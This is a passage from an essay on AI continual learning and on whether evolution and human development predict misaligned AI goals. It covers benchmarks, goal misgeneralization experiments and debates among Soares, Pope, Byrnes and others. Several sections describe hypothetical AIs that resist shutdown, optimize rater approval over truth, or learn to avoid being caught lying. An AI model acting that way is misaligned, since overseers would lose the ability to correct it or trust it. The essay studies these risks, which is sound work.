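Developers have a simpler remedy, which is to save text. The software around a model, called a harness, can store records of past work and put them back into later prompts. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) expresses the difference in symbols. If θ stands for the weights, *s* for everything stored outside them and *e* for new experience, learning in general is

(θ, *s*) + *e* → (new θ, new *s*)

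Today's agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools, mostly leave θ alone and change only *s*.

A test of whether this works has to use tasks the model can't already know from pretraining. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with strange hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times with fixed weights. The researchers measured the gain as the average score in the last few attempts minus the average in the first few. Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game.

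| Player | What carries over between attempts | Gain | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Nothing | −5.1 | 53.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Full record of earlier attempts, in the prompt | +11.4 | 60.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | Whatever the harness keeps; the agent can also use files and run code | +21.3 | 74.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | The same, in a harness made for the model | +27.1 | 81.8 |
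| Best student in each game | Human memory | +21.6 | 84.3 |

Claude Opus 5 improved as much as the best students when it had stored experience, and not at all when the same weights ran without it. This is much stronger evidence of an inner learner than the regression experiments, because the rules were new and the agents had to discover them by acting. The harness also gave agents better ways to plan and calculate, so memory can't explain all the differences between the rows.

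The students still explored more. Among the top three in each game, a bad attempt was followed by a new personal best 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the agents, which tended to repeat whatever had worked. Stored notes can reduce exploration further. In a game where players combine ingredients to make gems, one agent tried a combination that failed, then wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have succeeded. With the model Kimi K3, keeping the raw record worked better than any tested method of turning it into lessons.

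Some models also learned which actions worked without learning why they worked. When Li and colleagues changed the characters and layout between attempts but kept the rules, Claude Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast as before, though Opus 5 slowed only slightly. In a game with a series of bosses, Opus 5 applied what it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each boss's preferences from scratch.

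Longer projects are harder. *Continual Learning Exam* consists of 120 professional tasks, each with five linked assignments. In one, an agent compares two versions of a chip design and later has to use its findings to fix bugs and write warnings for customers. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7 percent of the assignments and all five in 23.3 percent of the tasks. Those figures understate how much the agents learned, because an assignment counts as passed only if the work meets every criterion, and after one failure the remaining assignments in the task also count as failed. There is no standard measure of this ability yet. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes five other tests of it from 2025 and 2026 and adds its own.

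### How much of a learner is there?

A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, roughly what a child in a talkative home hears in three weeks by Frank's upper estimate. Within that context, a leading model can discover unfamiliar rules about as well as a bright student, and it can go further by rereading its notes. But a person who has practised something for a year no longer needs the instructions, while a model has to reread them every time, and they take up space in a limited context.

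So pretraining has produced an inner learner, as the evolution analogy requires, but it learns over the length of a project, not a lifetime. It also differs from a person in what it learns. In Byrnes's account of the brain, innate rewards keep changing what a person wants as well as what they know. None of the three mechanisms described above includes such a reward. They explain how a network finds a pattern or fits a rule, but not whether a model's aims could drift over a long piece of work.

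That possibility is a reason to take the inner learner seriously even at its present size. Olsson and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that in-context learning makes a model's behavior after a long context harder to anticipate. They also noted that in-context learning would be an obvious place for a mesa-optimizer's hidden planning to occur, whether or not any occurs today. Stored notes are at least in plain text, so developers can read them, unlike a person's synapses.

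If methods like the sleep phase come into general use, this advantage will shrink, because what a model learns during use will end up in its weights. The learning analogy would then fit much better, because one set of weights would keep changing through training and use, as a brain does, and there would no longer be a separate inner learner to compare with an organism.

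## Does human evolution show that trained goals will miss their target?

The best-known argument from evolution to AI starts from the mismatch between what natural selection favoured and what people want. Pinker discusses the same mismatch outside the AI debate, asking in *Against Nature* why people use contraception, adopt children or stay celibate if selection favours having children.

### The argument

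Yudkowsky and Soares have put the argument in several ways, but it comes down to four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured one thing in our ancestors, which was inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The people it produced want other things, such as food, sex and status. In the ancestral environment, getting these usually raised fitness.
3. Technology has since separated them from fitness. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, and artificial sweeteners taste sweet but provide almost no energy.
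4. AI training also adjusts a system's insides until its outward behaviour scores well. An AI trained for one target will therefore come to want something else, and the difference will matter once it has options it never had in training.

The second step is easy to accept after considering what a real fitness maximizer would do. Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of art and scenery with a calculating module that serves your survival better. He would refuse, though a fitness maximizer would accept as long as the change didn't put off potential mates. He also doubts that parents would stop loving their children if the children somehow gave up their genomes. A commenter on the post adds that evolutionary psychologists have thought this way since the late 1980s, when Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected the idea that animals calculate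 fitness and argued that they have many separate adaptations for things like food and mates.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains why selection would produce such a mixture. Evolution could get our ancestors to eat well by connecting the taste of sugar to an existing reward system. Making them care about nutrition itself would have required genes that gave them a concept of health and knowledge of which foods promote it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to take similar shortcuts, because it keeps whatever most easily improves the score.

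MIRI's *AGI Ruin* adds that training corrects beliefs more reliably than goals. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which raise the error and so change the weights. But if a goal differs from the intended one only in situations that never come up in training, it causes no errors during training and so isn't corrected.

Soares asks people to separate two claims. The first, which he hopes everyone will accept, is that humans don't maximize fitness. The second, which is more controversial, is that the future would be bad if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that people care about fitness. Most of the objections below are about whether evolution supports the second claim.

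### Were ancestral and modern people the same system?

The argument treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope replies that each brain starts learning afresh and continues throughout life, so a hunter-gatherer and an office worker are the results of two different training runs. If a developer trains one copy of a network on chess and another on poker, the two will behave differently, but this doesn't show how the chess network would behave if it were given poker. Pope thinks comparing ancestral and modern behaviour tells us equally little about a model that developers train once and then release.

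The objection is sound but incomplete. The drives that selection shaped in the old environment carried over to the new one, because the genome still produces roughly the same drives as it did 100,000 years ago.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor match for AI training, but in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* he uses a story to keep the part of the analogy he thinks matters. In the story, a clever but not all-knowing designer called Ev created humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high genetic fitness. Ev gave them a learning algorithm and sensible innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sugar, then tested them in Africa, where they did well. Returning today, Ev finds people taking Ozempic to suppress hunger and hormones to prevent pregnancy, and satisfying their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. These people all grew up in the modern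 world, as Pope says, but Ev is still surprised, because drives that produced one set of aims in the test environment have produced a different set here.

So Pope's objection changes which mistake evolution can illustrate. Human evolution resembles checking a reward function in one set of training environments and then using it to train a new model in another. It is much less like releasing a finished model with fixed weights. Some human cases do look more like deployment. For example, many women were already adults when the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960 and they started using it. Pope could fairly answer that their brains were still learning.

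### Did selection have a target at all?

Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, attacks the first step. Suppose a breeder has 100 moths and wants paler ones. One gene controls their colour and has a light and a dark variant. Of the moths, 36 carry two light copies, 48 carry one of each, and 16 carry two dark copies. The breeder judges by eye and mates all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each parent contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, then

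light copies = 36 × 100 + 36 × 50 = 5,400, up from 120, so fitness = 5,400 / 120 = 45

dark copies = 36 × 50 + 8 × 100 = 2,600, up from 80, so fitness = 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

The breeder was selecting for pale wings, and the light variant's higher fitness only measures how strongly the breeding favoured them. Fitness is calculated the same way when birds do the selecting, and the colour they favour can change. Dark peppered moths became common in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones returned when the air cleared.

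On this account, selection gave people a mixture of desires, including for sex, for having children and for looking after them, and most people still have all of them. Sotala also disputes that contraception broke an old link between sex and offspring, because people limited the size of their families long before contraception. In one study of the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers generally raise fewer children than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. In a 2022 survey, only 22 percent of people neither had children nor wanted them. Sotala therefore draws nearly the opposite lesson from evolution. People have kept the desires selection gave them, even though what it favoured kept changing, so an AI trained consistently for one thing should keep to it even better.

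In a long comment under the essay, one reader accepts most of these facts but rejects the conclusion. The colour that selection favours in moths isn't arbitrary, because it depends on which moths survive and reproduce. Similarly, when a Go program trains against copies of itself, a tactic may work early and fail once the opponents learn to counter it, but the criterion is always winning. The argument is that people's old desires now have different consequences, which doesn't require people to have acquired new ones.

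In reply, Sotala separated a weak version of the argument from a strong one. In the weak version, which Sotala accepts, we have no particular reason to expect a trained behaviour to keep serving its original purpose if circumstances change enough. In the strong version, we have good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart from its purpose until it is practically unrecognisable. Sotala does not think human history supports this. The commenter answered that the argument only ever needed the weak version. That depends on the conclusion being drawn. The weak version justifies testing a model in unfamiliar situations before trusting it there, but it doesn't show that the model will fail.

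### Have people really done badly by evolution's standard?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks human evolution is an example of successful alignment, not the failure it is usually taken to be. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Cannell, 2023) measures success by the number of gene copies and estimates that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, Cannell would expect to find ruins left by intelligent animals that died out this way, and he knows of none. Byrnes attributes a similar view to the AI forecaster Katja Grace. He summarises their shared position as the view that people still have some children and may one day spread across the universe, which ought to count as success.

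One reply is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even when this harms the species. It doesn't favour large populations. In an example Sotala takes from a textbook, some fruiting bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The gene for a trunk spreads because the neighbours die. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

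Human numbers are also weak evidence about what people want. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with Cannell, a critic points out that technology makes people more powerful whatever they are trying to achieve, and that a larger population came with it. People's free choices are better evidence. Few men are eager to donate sperm, although it is an easy way to have more descendants, and many couples who could afford another child decide against it. By the same reasoning, an AI system's becoming very widespread wouldn't show that it wanted what its developers wanted, because surviving and acquiring resources would help it achieve almost any goal.

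Cannell accepts that individuals vary a great deal and that many are not trying to maximize their fitness. He thinks this hardly matters, because a population can do well by some standard even if most of its members ignore it. He applies the same reasoning to AI, where the errors of many different systems might partly cancel out. But he admits that the comparison fails if a single system quickly takes over the world, which he considers unlikely. He likens that to one medieval person gaining magical powers, and gives a 50 to 90 percent chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness. He considers the remaining risk of disaster high. His optimism therefore depends on there being many AI systems, none of them dominant, and we can't learn from evolution whether that will be so.

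Neither side can settle how large the miss is, because evolution has no specified goal to measure it against. It is unclear, for example, whether replacing human DNA with a more durable molecule would be a triumph for human fitness or the end of it. Byrnes calls such questions "very stupid", since Ev is a fictional character and could have had either goal. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), an essay by a critic of the analogy, argues that heredity is about traits, not any particular molecule, since an animal would gain nothing by packing extra copies of its DNA into every cell. If that is right, parents who want children like themselves already want much of what selection favours, and Soares's question about children without genomes proves less than it seems to.

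By the end of the dialogue, Cannell's critic had stopped describing evolution as having a goal but still thought the analogy held, because a process had selected very hard for one thing and produced minds that pursue another. Soares isn't reassured by the claim that evolution was too incoherent to want anything, because an AI might look at the jumble of human wishes and conclude the same about us.

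### Could evolution have succeeded?

Yudkowsky himself notes in *Thou Art Godshatter* that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. This suggests another reason people don't pursue it. Selection can act only on differences between individuals. If no ancestral human could think about inclusive fitness, none could have valued it more than others did, so selection had no such difference to favour.

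Putting the concept of genetic fitness directly into the genome would have been very hard. Hubinger and colleagues observed in 2019 that early humans could not perceive DNA or how their actions affected its spread, so evolution would have had to supply all of that knowledge in advance. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further, arguing that no genome could guarantee an adult who wants something so abstract, whatever the person's upbringing. If so, evolution's failure tells us very little about developers, who adjust the trained network itself. A developer who could choose only the network's layout and a few training settings would be in a similar position to evolution, but nobody tries to align a model that way.

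The strongest objection to the argument is that a language model can represent its trainers' aims, at least roughly, by the time post-training begins, because it has read millions of descriptions of what people want and what they consider kind or harmful. Post-training therefore avoids one large obstacle that evolution faced.

But a model can have a concept without pursuing it. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that the same training data can fit two different goals. In most conversations, being helpful and getting the user to say you are helpful lead to the same answer, so a model with either goal would get the same scores. *AGI Ruin* adds that human raters make systematic mistakes. If they regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a model that aims at their approval will score higher than one that aims at the truth. Training would then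 favour the unintended goal even though the model understands the intended one.

Evolution also failed to make people prioritize reproductive goals they could understand. Our ancestors knew what children and grandchildren were, and a person who wanted grandchildren above everything else would probably have had more of them. But most people want grandchildren alongside comfort, status and many other things. Perhaps genes can't easily connect a drive to a learned idea such as "grandchild". If so, this is another limitation that developers don't share.

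### What a good training score leaves open

Each of these objections rests on a real difference between evolution and AI training, but the worry that trained goals will miss their target does not depend on evolution. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues, without mentioning biology, that a large network can reach a low training error in many ways, and the error alone doesn't show which one the network found. Gradient descent, like selection, can therefore produce two networks that behave identically on every training example but differently elsewhere.

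Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of the screen and has to jump over pits and avoid monsters. The agent received a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. The layout changed from one level to the next, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a route.

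The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents were still good at jumping and avoiding monsters, but they often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. Throughout training, going for the coin and going for the end of the level had earned the same reward, as in the imagined mazes with red doors.

Langosco and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the system still behaves as if it is competently pursuing a goal. An agent that fell into the first pit would also have missed the coin, but only because its skills had failed. An agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal is more worrying, because it can do a lot to achieve that goal.

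Another of their games is closer to the human case. Agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were more chests than keys. When the researchers made keys plentiful, agents often kept collecting keys they didn't need. Keys had always been worth collecting in training, much as sugar was worth eating for our ancestors.

The CoinRun failure was also fairly easy to reduce. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels, agents ignored it much less often. Evolution could not do the equivalent, which would have been to occasionally expose our ancestors to contraceptives and sweeteners.

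CoinRun shows that gradient descent can produce this kind of failure, but it is weak evidence about how often language models will fail in the same way. The agents were small networks that began with random weights and saw only the game, and nobody could tell them that the coin was what mattered. A language model starts post-training with an understanding of goals and instructions, and developers train it on a wide variety of tasks, so fewer unintended goals will lead to the same behavior as the intended one on all of them. On the other hand, moving a coin is simple, whereas separating real helpfulness from the appearance of it requires examples in which the two differ and raters who can tell which is which. Researchers have since looked for similar failures in current language models.

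### How much can one species prove?

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts one conclusion from human evolution: a process that selects for something can produce minds whose goals don't amount to maximizing it. Humans are enough to establish this, so we can't assume that a system must want whatever its training score measured.

Evolution is a poor guide to how likely such a miss is in AI, partly because it offers only one case of a general intelligence. Suppose we knew nothing about how often optimization processes miss, and thought every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. After seeing one miss in one trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of a miss next time as

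(1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3

Before the trial it was 1/2. Even this small increase is justified only if evolution and AI training are cases of the same kind, which Pope and the other critics deny. Yudkowsky's much greater confidence must come mainly from his view of how optimization works, with evolution as an illustration.

How far human goals miss evolution's target depends on what we measure. The survey Sotala cites suggests that more than three quarters of people have or want children. But nearly everyone has far fewer descendants than they could if they cared about nothing else. Soares thinks this second comparison is closer to what a powerful AI would do, because small differences between goals grow when something pursues one of them to an extreme. That is plausible for an AI that pursues a single goal without limit and meets no opposition. It is a separate question whether AI training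 produces anything like that, and people are a weak precedent for it because hardly anyone pursues a single goal that way.

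## What does a human lifetime show about how rewards become values?

If training corresponds to one lifetime, we should judge how closely a mind's goals match its training by comparing what a person comes to care about with the innate drives that reinforce their behaviour. Inclusive genetic fitness is then the wrong standard. Some adults will go without sleep for chess or a particular football club, though nobody is born caring about either.

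Pope thinks human learning should count for far more than evolution in predicting how training produces values. He once gave human learning about 60 percent of the weight, evolution 4 percent, and other evidence, such as economics and machine learning experiments, the rest. He favored human learning partly because humans evolved only once, while billions of people have grown up with slightly different drives in different surroundings. He has since moved much of the weight to machine learning research.

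### How something becomes valued for itself

Alignment researcher Alex Turner gives an example in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) of someone buying pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers a reward signal in the brain. The brain then identifies which recent thoughts and decisions led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations, a step called credit assignment. Those thoughts were probably about the friends, the shop and the pizza. Few people think about their reward circuitry then, so the reward doesn't strengthen a desire for reward itself.

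Rewards can become values only if the brain has concepts that the reward can attach to. A baby learns to recognise its mother partly by predicting what it will see and hear, and food and warmth often arrive when she does. In time the thought of her becomes appealing in itself, and the child wants her company even when it is warm and fed. The genome can't contain a description of a particular mother, but it can specify drives that lead nearly every child to love its mother.

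Computer programs that learn by reinforcement have a similar gap between the reward and what they learn to pursue. In policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms Turner had in mind, the program takes an action, receives a score and changes each weight:

weight change = η × reward × (slope of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the network gave to the action it took, and the slope is how much ln *p* rises as that weight increases. The reward is only a multiplier, so a network can go through millions of these updates without representing the reward.

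Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processing that led the robot to find and grab the rubbish. The robot may later discover that the button causes these updates, but no past reward has strengthened plans to press it. The robot may even have a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to care about the button instead of the rubbish.

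People can treat cocaine in the same way. Byrnes knows that it is rewarding but doesn't want any. *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023) explains that the decision to take cocaine depends on whether the thought of taking it is appealing when it comes to mind. A person can correctly expect a large reward from the drug and still find that thought repellent.

Some reinforcement learning algorithms come with proofs that they will find the most rewarding behaviour, but the proofs assume that the learner tries everything. Suppose a program chooses repeatedly between a drug and something else, and *p* is its current probability of choosing the drug. Under the rule above, its preference for the drug, measured as the logarithm of the odds, changes on average with each choice by

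η × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (reward from the drug − reward from the alternative)

People who avoid cocaine don't have the experience that would teach them to want it. The program behaves similarly, because the rate at which it learns to choose the drug is proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability of taking the drug. That product is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.001 when *p* is 0.001, so the program learns about 250 times more slowly in the second case.

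Turner accepts that the argument doesn't cover a program designed to predict its own future reward and plan for the highest total. He also acknowledges that some people pursue pleasure for its own sake, and guesses that most would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza without the pleasure. In 2025 he added that he had overlooked pretraining. A child receives many rewards before learning what a reward is, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about reward functions when reinforcement learning begins. The model may therefore think about its score while earning it, and training could then strengthen that thought.

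### Do crude drives produce good values?

Turner and Pope find human development encouraging because people regularly come to care about things outside their own heads, even though their innate drives are crude. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure if it also killed someone they loved. Pope adds that such values tend to survive an increase in power, since someone who grew up loving dogs would be very unlikely to use new powers to rid the world of them. On this view, developers need to find the rewards and experiences that lead a learner to care about the right things, rather than write down a goal that would be safe to pursue to any extreme.

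The dog example shows only that a value can last. Nobody chose that value in advance, and a different childhood might have produced a fear of dogs. Pope himself describes people as misaligned with their reward function, because they keep pursuing old values when something else would now earn more reward. That persistence helps developers only if the right values formed first.

Another worry is that people are mostly kind to others of roughly equal power and treat many animals much worse. Defenders of the hopeful view answer that some people become vegans for the animals' sake, and that parents love their helpless children. So some process does produce concern for the weak. Studying that process is a reasonable research programme, but it is not yet a method for training an AI.

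### The designer who comes back

Byrnes agrees that people needn't pursue reward itself, and he is still pessimistic. His reasons come from the story of Ev, the designer who gave people their drives 100,000 years ago and returns today to see how they have turned out. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he matches each part of the story to something in AI development:

| In the story | In AI development |
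|---|---|
| Ev, who designs the drives and the learning algorithm | Programmers who build AGI |
| What a person learns in a lifetime | Training |
| Adults, who never stop learning | Trained AIs that also keep learning |
| 100,000 years in which people invent things without Ev | A period in which AIs work things out without detailed human approval |
| Modern desires that Ev didn't foresee | Desires that the programmers won't foresee |

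Ev knows every detail of the drives and the learning algorithm, but modern people still surprise her. Some care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky or which tattoos they have. Others dislike the attention system she gave them and take Adderall to change it. People raise puppies, talk to virtual friends and take fentanyl. Her tests in ancient Africa couldn't have revealed much of this, because few things there satisfied people's drives more easily than the behaviour she wanted.

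Byrnes sees a trend towards stimulating innate drives more directly, with ice cream, social media and fentanyl as examples. One person can refuse cocaine for life, but children inherit the drives and not their parents' acquired values, and inventors keep finding more direct ways to satisfy those drives. So the hopeful reading is more convincing for a single lifetime than for a civilisation over many generations.

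AI programmers would be in Ev's position if they chose a reward function, checked the results in tests and then left AIs to learn and invent without close supervision. One objection is that Ev should have foreseen many of her surprises. Byrnes replies that they look obvious only in hindsight, and that some programmers will be careless too. He takes more seriously the objection that programmers can watch their AIs, whereas Ev was away on Mount Olympus for 100,000 years. He says close supervision would make their position different from Ev's. But he argues that testing before release can't give much confidence, since he still can't predict what humanity will become despite having seen a great deal of human behaviour and knowing one human mind from the inside.

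Ev also had only crude ways to tell people what she wanted, but a commenter under the essay points out that language models learn about human wishes from personal anecdotes, court judgments and philosophy books. Byrnes answers that we can't tell from current models whether this knowledge would keep guiding an AI that went on learning by itself for years. That is fair, but we can't conclude from Ev's surprises that the knowledge would stop guiding it, because she never gave people a detailed description of what she wanted.

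### Where kindness comes from

Byrnes thinks people's most cherished values come from social drives, which make friendship and other people's approval rewarding. Nobody has written equivalents into an AI, and he says nobody yet knows how.

He explains the danger in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms look for the actions that best achieve an objective. If the objective is to make a human happy, drugging the human by force may score well. A trainer who tries to penalise lying can in practice penalise only the lies they detect, so the AI may learn to avoid getting caught.

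Most language models don't behave like this, and Byrnes accepts the obvious explanation that they learned to imitate people who aren't ruthless. But he thinks models get nearly all their ability from imitation, and that imitation can't take them far beyond human knowledge. He therefore expects developers to either replace language models with another kind of AI or make them rely much more on pursuing objectives. He expects ruthlessness in both cases unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

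A commenter under Byrnes's essay disputes the limit he puts on language models, arguing that people can invent things as new as writing, so a model that imitated people perfectly could too. Byrnes answers that models imitate what a person knows at one moment much better than they imitate how that person keeps learning. If models can go well beyond what people know, the important issue is whether the training that gets them there preserves the values they absorbed from text.

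The commenter argues that a model built on human imitation could learn to pursue objectives as people do, and people's social drives usually keep them from being ruthless. But the commenter also expects developers to produce ruthless systems by accident unless they really understand what they are doing or get extremely lucky. Byrnes replies by imagining millions of models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years. They would need some rule for deciding which new ideas to keep, and that rule would gradually dilute the influence of the text they were originally trained on.

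A person's social drives keep producing rewards every day, so ordinary friendships help maintain concern for others. Kindness that a model learned by imitation has no such support. It exists only in the weights, and further training can strengthen or weaken it, depending on what that training rewards.

One possible solution Byrnes mentions is to give AIs social drives like ours and accept whatever they come to value, much as people already entrust the future to the next generation. Virtual friends make him less comfortable with this idea, because if a chatbot can satisfy a person's social drives, an AI with similar drives might also find a substitute for real people.

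### What twins show about upbringing

Parents try to give their children good values, and twin studies measure how much difference the family home makes. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people. If *r* is the correlation between twins on some trait, the simplest estimates are

share due to genes = 2 × (*r* for identical twins − *r* for fraternal twins)

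share due to the shared environment = 2 × (*r* for fraternal twins) − (*r* for identical twins)

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.46 on a measure of sociability and fraternal twins at 0.23. Genes then account for 46 percent of the differences between people, and the shared environment, meaning everything besides genes that makes siblings alike, accounts for none. The other 54 percent comes from the nonshared environment, which includes separate experiences, chance and measurement error.

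Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined virtually all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14.5 million partly overlapping twin pairs. Genes accounted for 49 percent of the variation on average, and for 69 percent of traits the correlations fitted a model in which only genes make twins alike. The researchers concluded that the data ruled out a substantial role for the shared environment. However, *Missing compared to what?* points out that their own estimate of its role was small but not zero, at 17 percent across all traits.

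The figures for personality are lower. *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* (Sallis, Davey Smith and Munafò, 2018) reports that Polderman's team drew on 568 studies of temperament and personality, and that 84 percent of the twin correlations fitted the genes-only model. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025), a review, puts the genetic share at 30 to 60 percent and describes shared-environment effects as typically absent. *Nuanced HEXACO* looked at answers to individual personality questions in Croatia, Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom, and found a median shared-environment effect of zero in all four.

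Social traits mostly follow the same pattern. According to *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, the largest study of how adults form close relationships found no role for the shared environment, and the heritability of altruism tends to increase with age. Values and attitudes may be different. In *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, the environment twins shared had little effect on authoritarian attitudes in adolescence but a larger effect in older groups. *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency* notes that the shared environment also has lasting effects on some abnormal traits.

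These numbers don't show that parents are unimportant. As Scientific American's *There Is No Nature–Nurture War* points out, parents may affect siblings in different ways, which counts as nonshared environment. Some effects of parenting count as genetic. Schwaba and colleagues give the example of thrill-seeking teenagers who get into more trouble if their parents are permissive. Twin studies also can't detect the effect of anything that all the families do. If every family teaches its children equally well not to hit people, that teaching explains none of the differences between the children.

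### Are developers more like parents or genes?

Parents spend years rewarding and correcting their children, but twin studies show that the effect on adult personality is hard to detect. Byrnes thinks this is what we should expect if people learn by reinforcement throughout life, because parents don't control the reward that matters. His example is a child who finds defiant thoughts rewarding. If he is right, the studies are less discouraging for anyone hoping to train values into an AI than they first seem. The table compares the child's inner reward with parents' praise and, in the last column, with post-training.

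| | Child's inner reward | Parents' praise | Score in post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it responds to | Thoughts as well as actions | Behaviour the parents notice | Usually, output that a rater or program can check |
| Does it always reinforce? | Yes | No, the child may even dislike it | Yes |
| How often | Perhaps 3,000 times a day | A few times a day | For every scored answer |

Developers, like breeders, have more control than parents. They even set the reward function, and in Byrnes's account, personality is heritable because people inherit different reward functions. But developers, like parents, usually reward behavior rather than the reasons for it, so a model can earn the reward while pursuing something else, like a child who misbehaves only when nobody is looking.

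Byrnes's other explanation is that learning continues after childhood. People first learn what works around their parents, then what works around friends and colleagues, and much of the earlier learning fades. Childhood accents and some phobias are exceptions. A deployed language model is more like the exceptions, because its weights are fixed and new inputs can't overwrite its training. If developers let models keep learning during use, the models' values could shift towards whatever brought reward in the new setting, as a teenager's do after leaving home.

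Identical twins who grow up in the same home differ in personality despite having the same genes, although part of the measured difference is error. So even a developer who controlled the reward function and the broad course of training might get models with different values from two runs of the same process. Unlike parents, though, the developer can test both models, choose one and copy it exactly.

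### Which forecasts depend on the reward function?

The reward function matters most for forecasts about an AI that keeps learning for a long time. If such an AI is rewarded for treating people well only when raters can see it, its kindness depends on early training that later learning may undo. The long drift Ev finds also comes mainly from the drives, because they stayed the same while people's values changed.

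Whether an AI will pursue its own score depends more on the learning process than on the reward function. Two developers could use the same reward function, but one could start with a random network and the other with a pretrained model. The random network can't form a plan about its score until it has some concept of it, and by then training may have given it other aims. The pretrained model may have that concept from the first update, but it also starts with detailed concepts of honesty and kindness. Which of these concepts training strengthens will depend on which ones the model is using when it earns a reward, and we can't learn that from a human childhood.

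## Does human evolution foretell a sharp left turn in AI?

People 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but they made stone tools and their descendants make nuclear weapons. Soares thinks AI will go through a comparable change. He argues that an AI's abilities will at some point spread quickly to many new fields, and that its good behaviour will not spread with them. Human history could support one of these claims without supporting the other.

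### Why abilities and good behaviour might separate

Soares points out that people now outperform every other animal on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, and that the best performance on these measures began to improve much faster when humans came along. He explains this change with what he calls an attractor well. Many different tasks require the same thinking skills, much as counting apples and counting coins require the same arithmetic. A system that has learned enough of these skills can use them in fields it never trained on, so training pushes it towards general competence even if nobody is aiming for that.

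Nothing similar pulls a system towards the goals its developers want, since clear thinking is as useful for making a poison as for making a medicine. Soares adds that competence works against some trained restrictions, because a system can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running, which gives a capable one a reason to resist being shut down. In his story, a company trains an AI in video games, and the AI learns both to accept shutdown and not to assume that bad outcomes are unlikely. The second lesson still works after the leap, but the shutdown training fails.

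Soares would not be reassured by an AI that had passed every earlier test of good behaviour. Chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason a chimp with enhanced intelligence would be more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up hunger and eat only for the sake of its genes. He admits this makes his prediction hard to test in advance. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might AI reaching certain milestones without a leap, though he can't say which milestones.

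He does not mean recursive self-improvement, in which AIs design better AIs. Humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

### How culture could explain the human leap

Pope agrees that human abilities rose sharply, but he thinks the cause was culture and that AI training has no equivalent. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he argues that most animals lose what they have learned when they die, whereas people pass some of it on. Brains learn so much faster than genes change that saving even a tiny fraction makes an enormous difference. He supposes that culture preserves one part in 10,000 of what a brain learns from its 1.2 billion updates per generation:

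1,200,000,000 / 10,000 = 120,000

Natural selection makes one update per generation, while culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster. On this account, human brains improved smoothly for a long time with little effect on what people could do. Human abilities grew suddenly when each generation began to build on what earlier ones had learned.

The ratio depends on treating one brain update as equal to one genetic update. It holds if each is worth about one bit, Worden's estimate for natural selection. With MacKay's more generous estimate of about 4,000 bits per generation, it drops to 30. Pope thinks the ratio is too low, because a brain update probably accumulates information better than a genetic one. The fraction that survives is also an assumption, so the calculation shows how a leap could happen but doesn't measure the actual leap.

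### Does AI training waste as much?

Gradient descent doesn't discard a lifetime of learning after every step. Developers do usually start each new model from scratch, but Pope argues that this wastes little, because each leading model uses so much more computation than the last. Suppose it uses ten times as much. All the earlier models together then used

1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

of the computation that went into the newest one. If developers could somehow reuse all of it, they would gain 11 percent. If each model used only three times as much as the last, they would gain 50 percent, which is still nothing like 100,000-fold.

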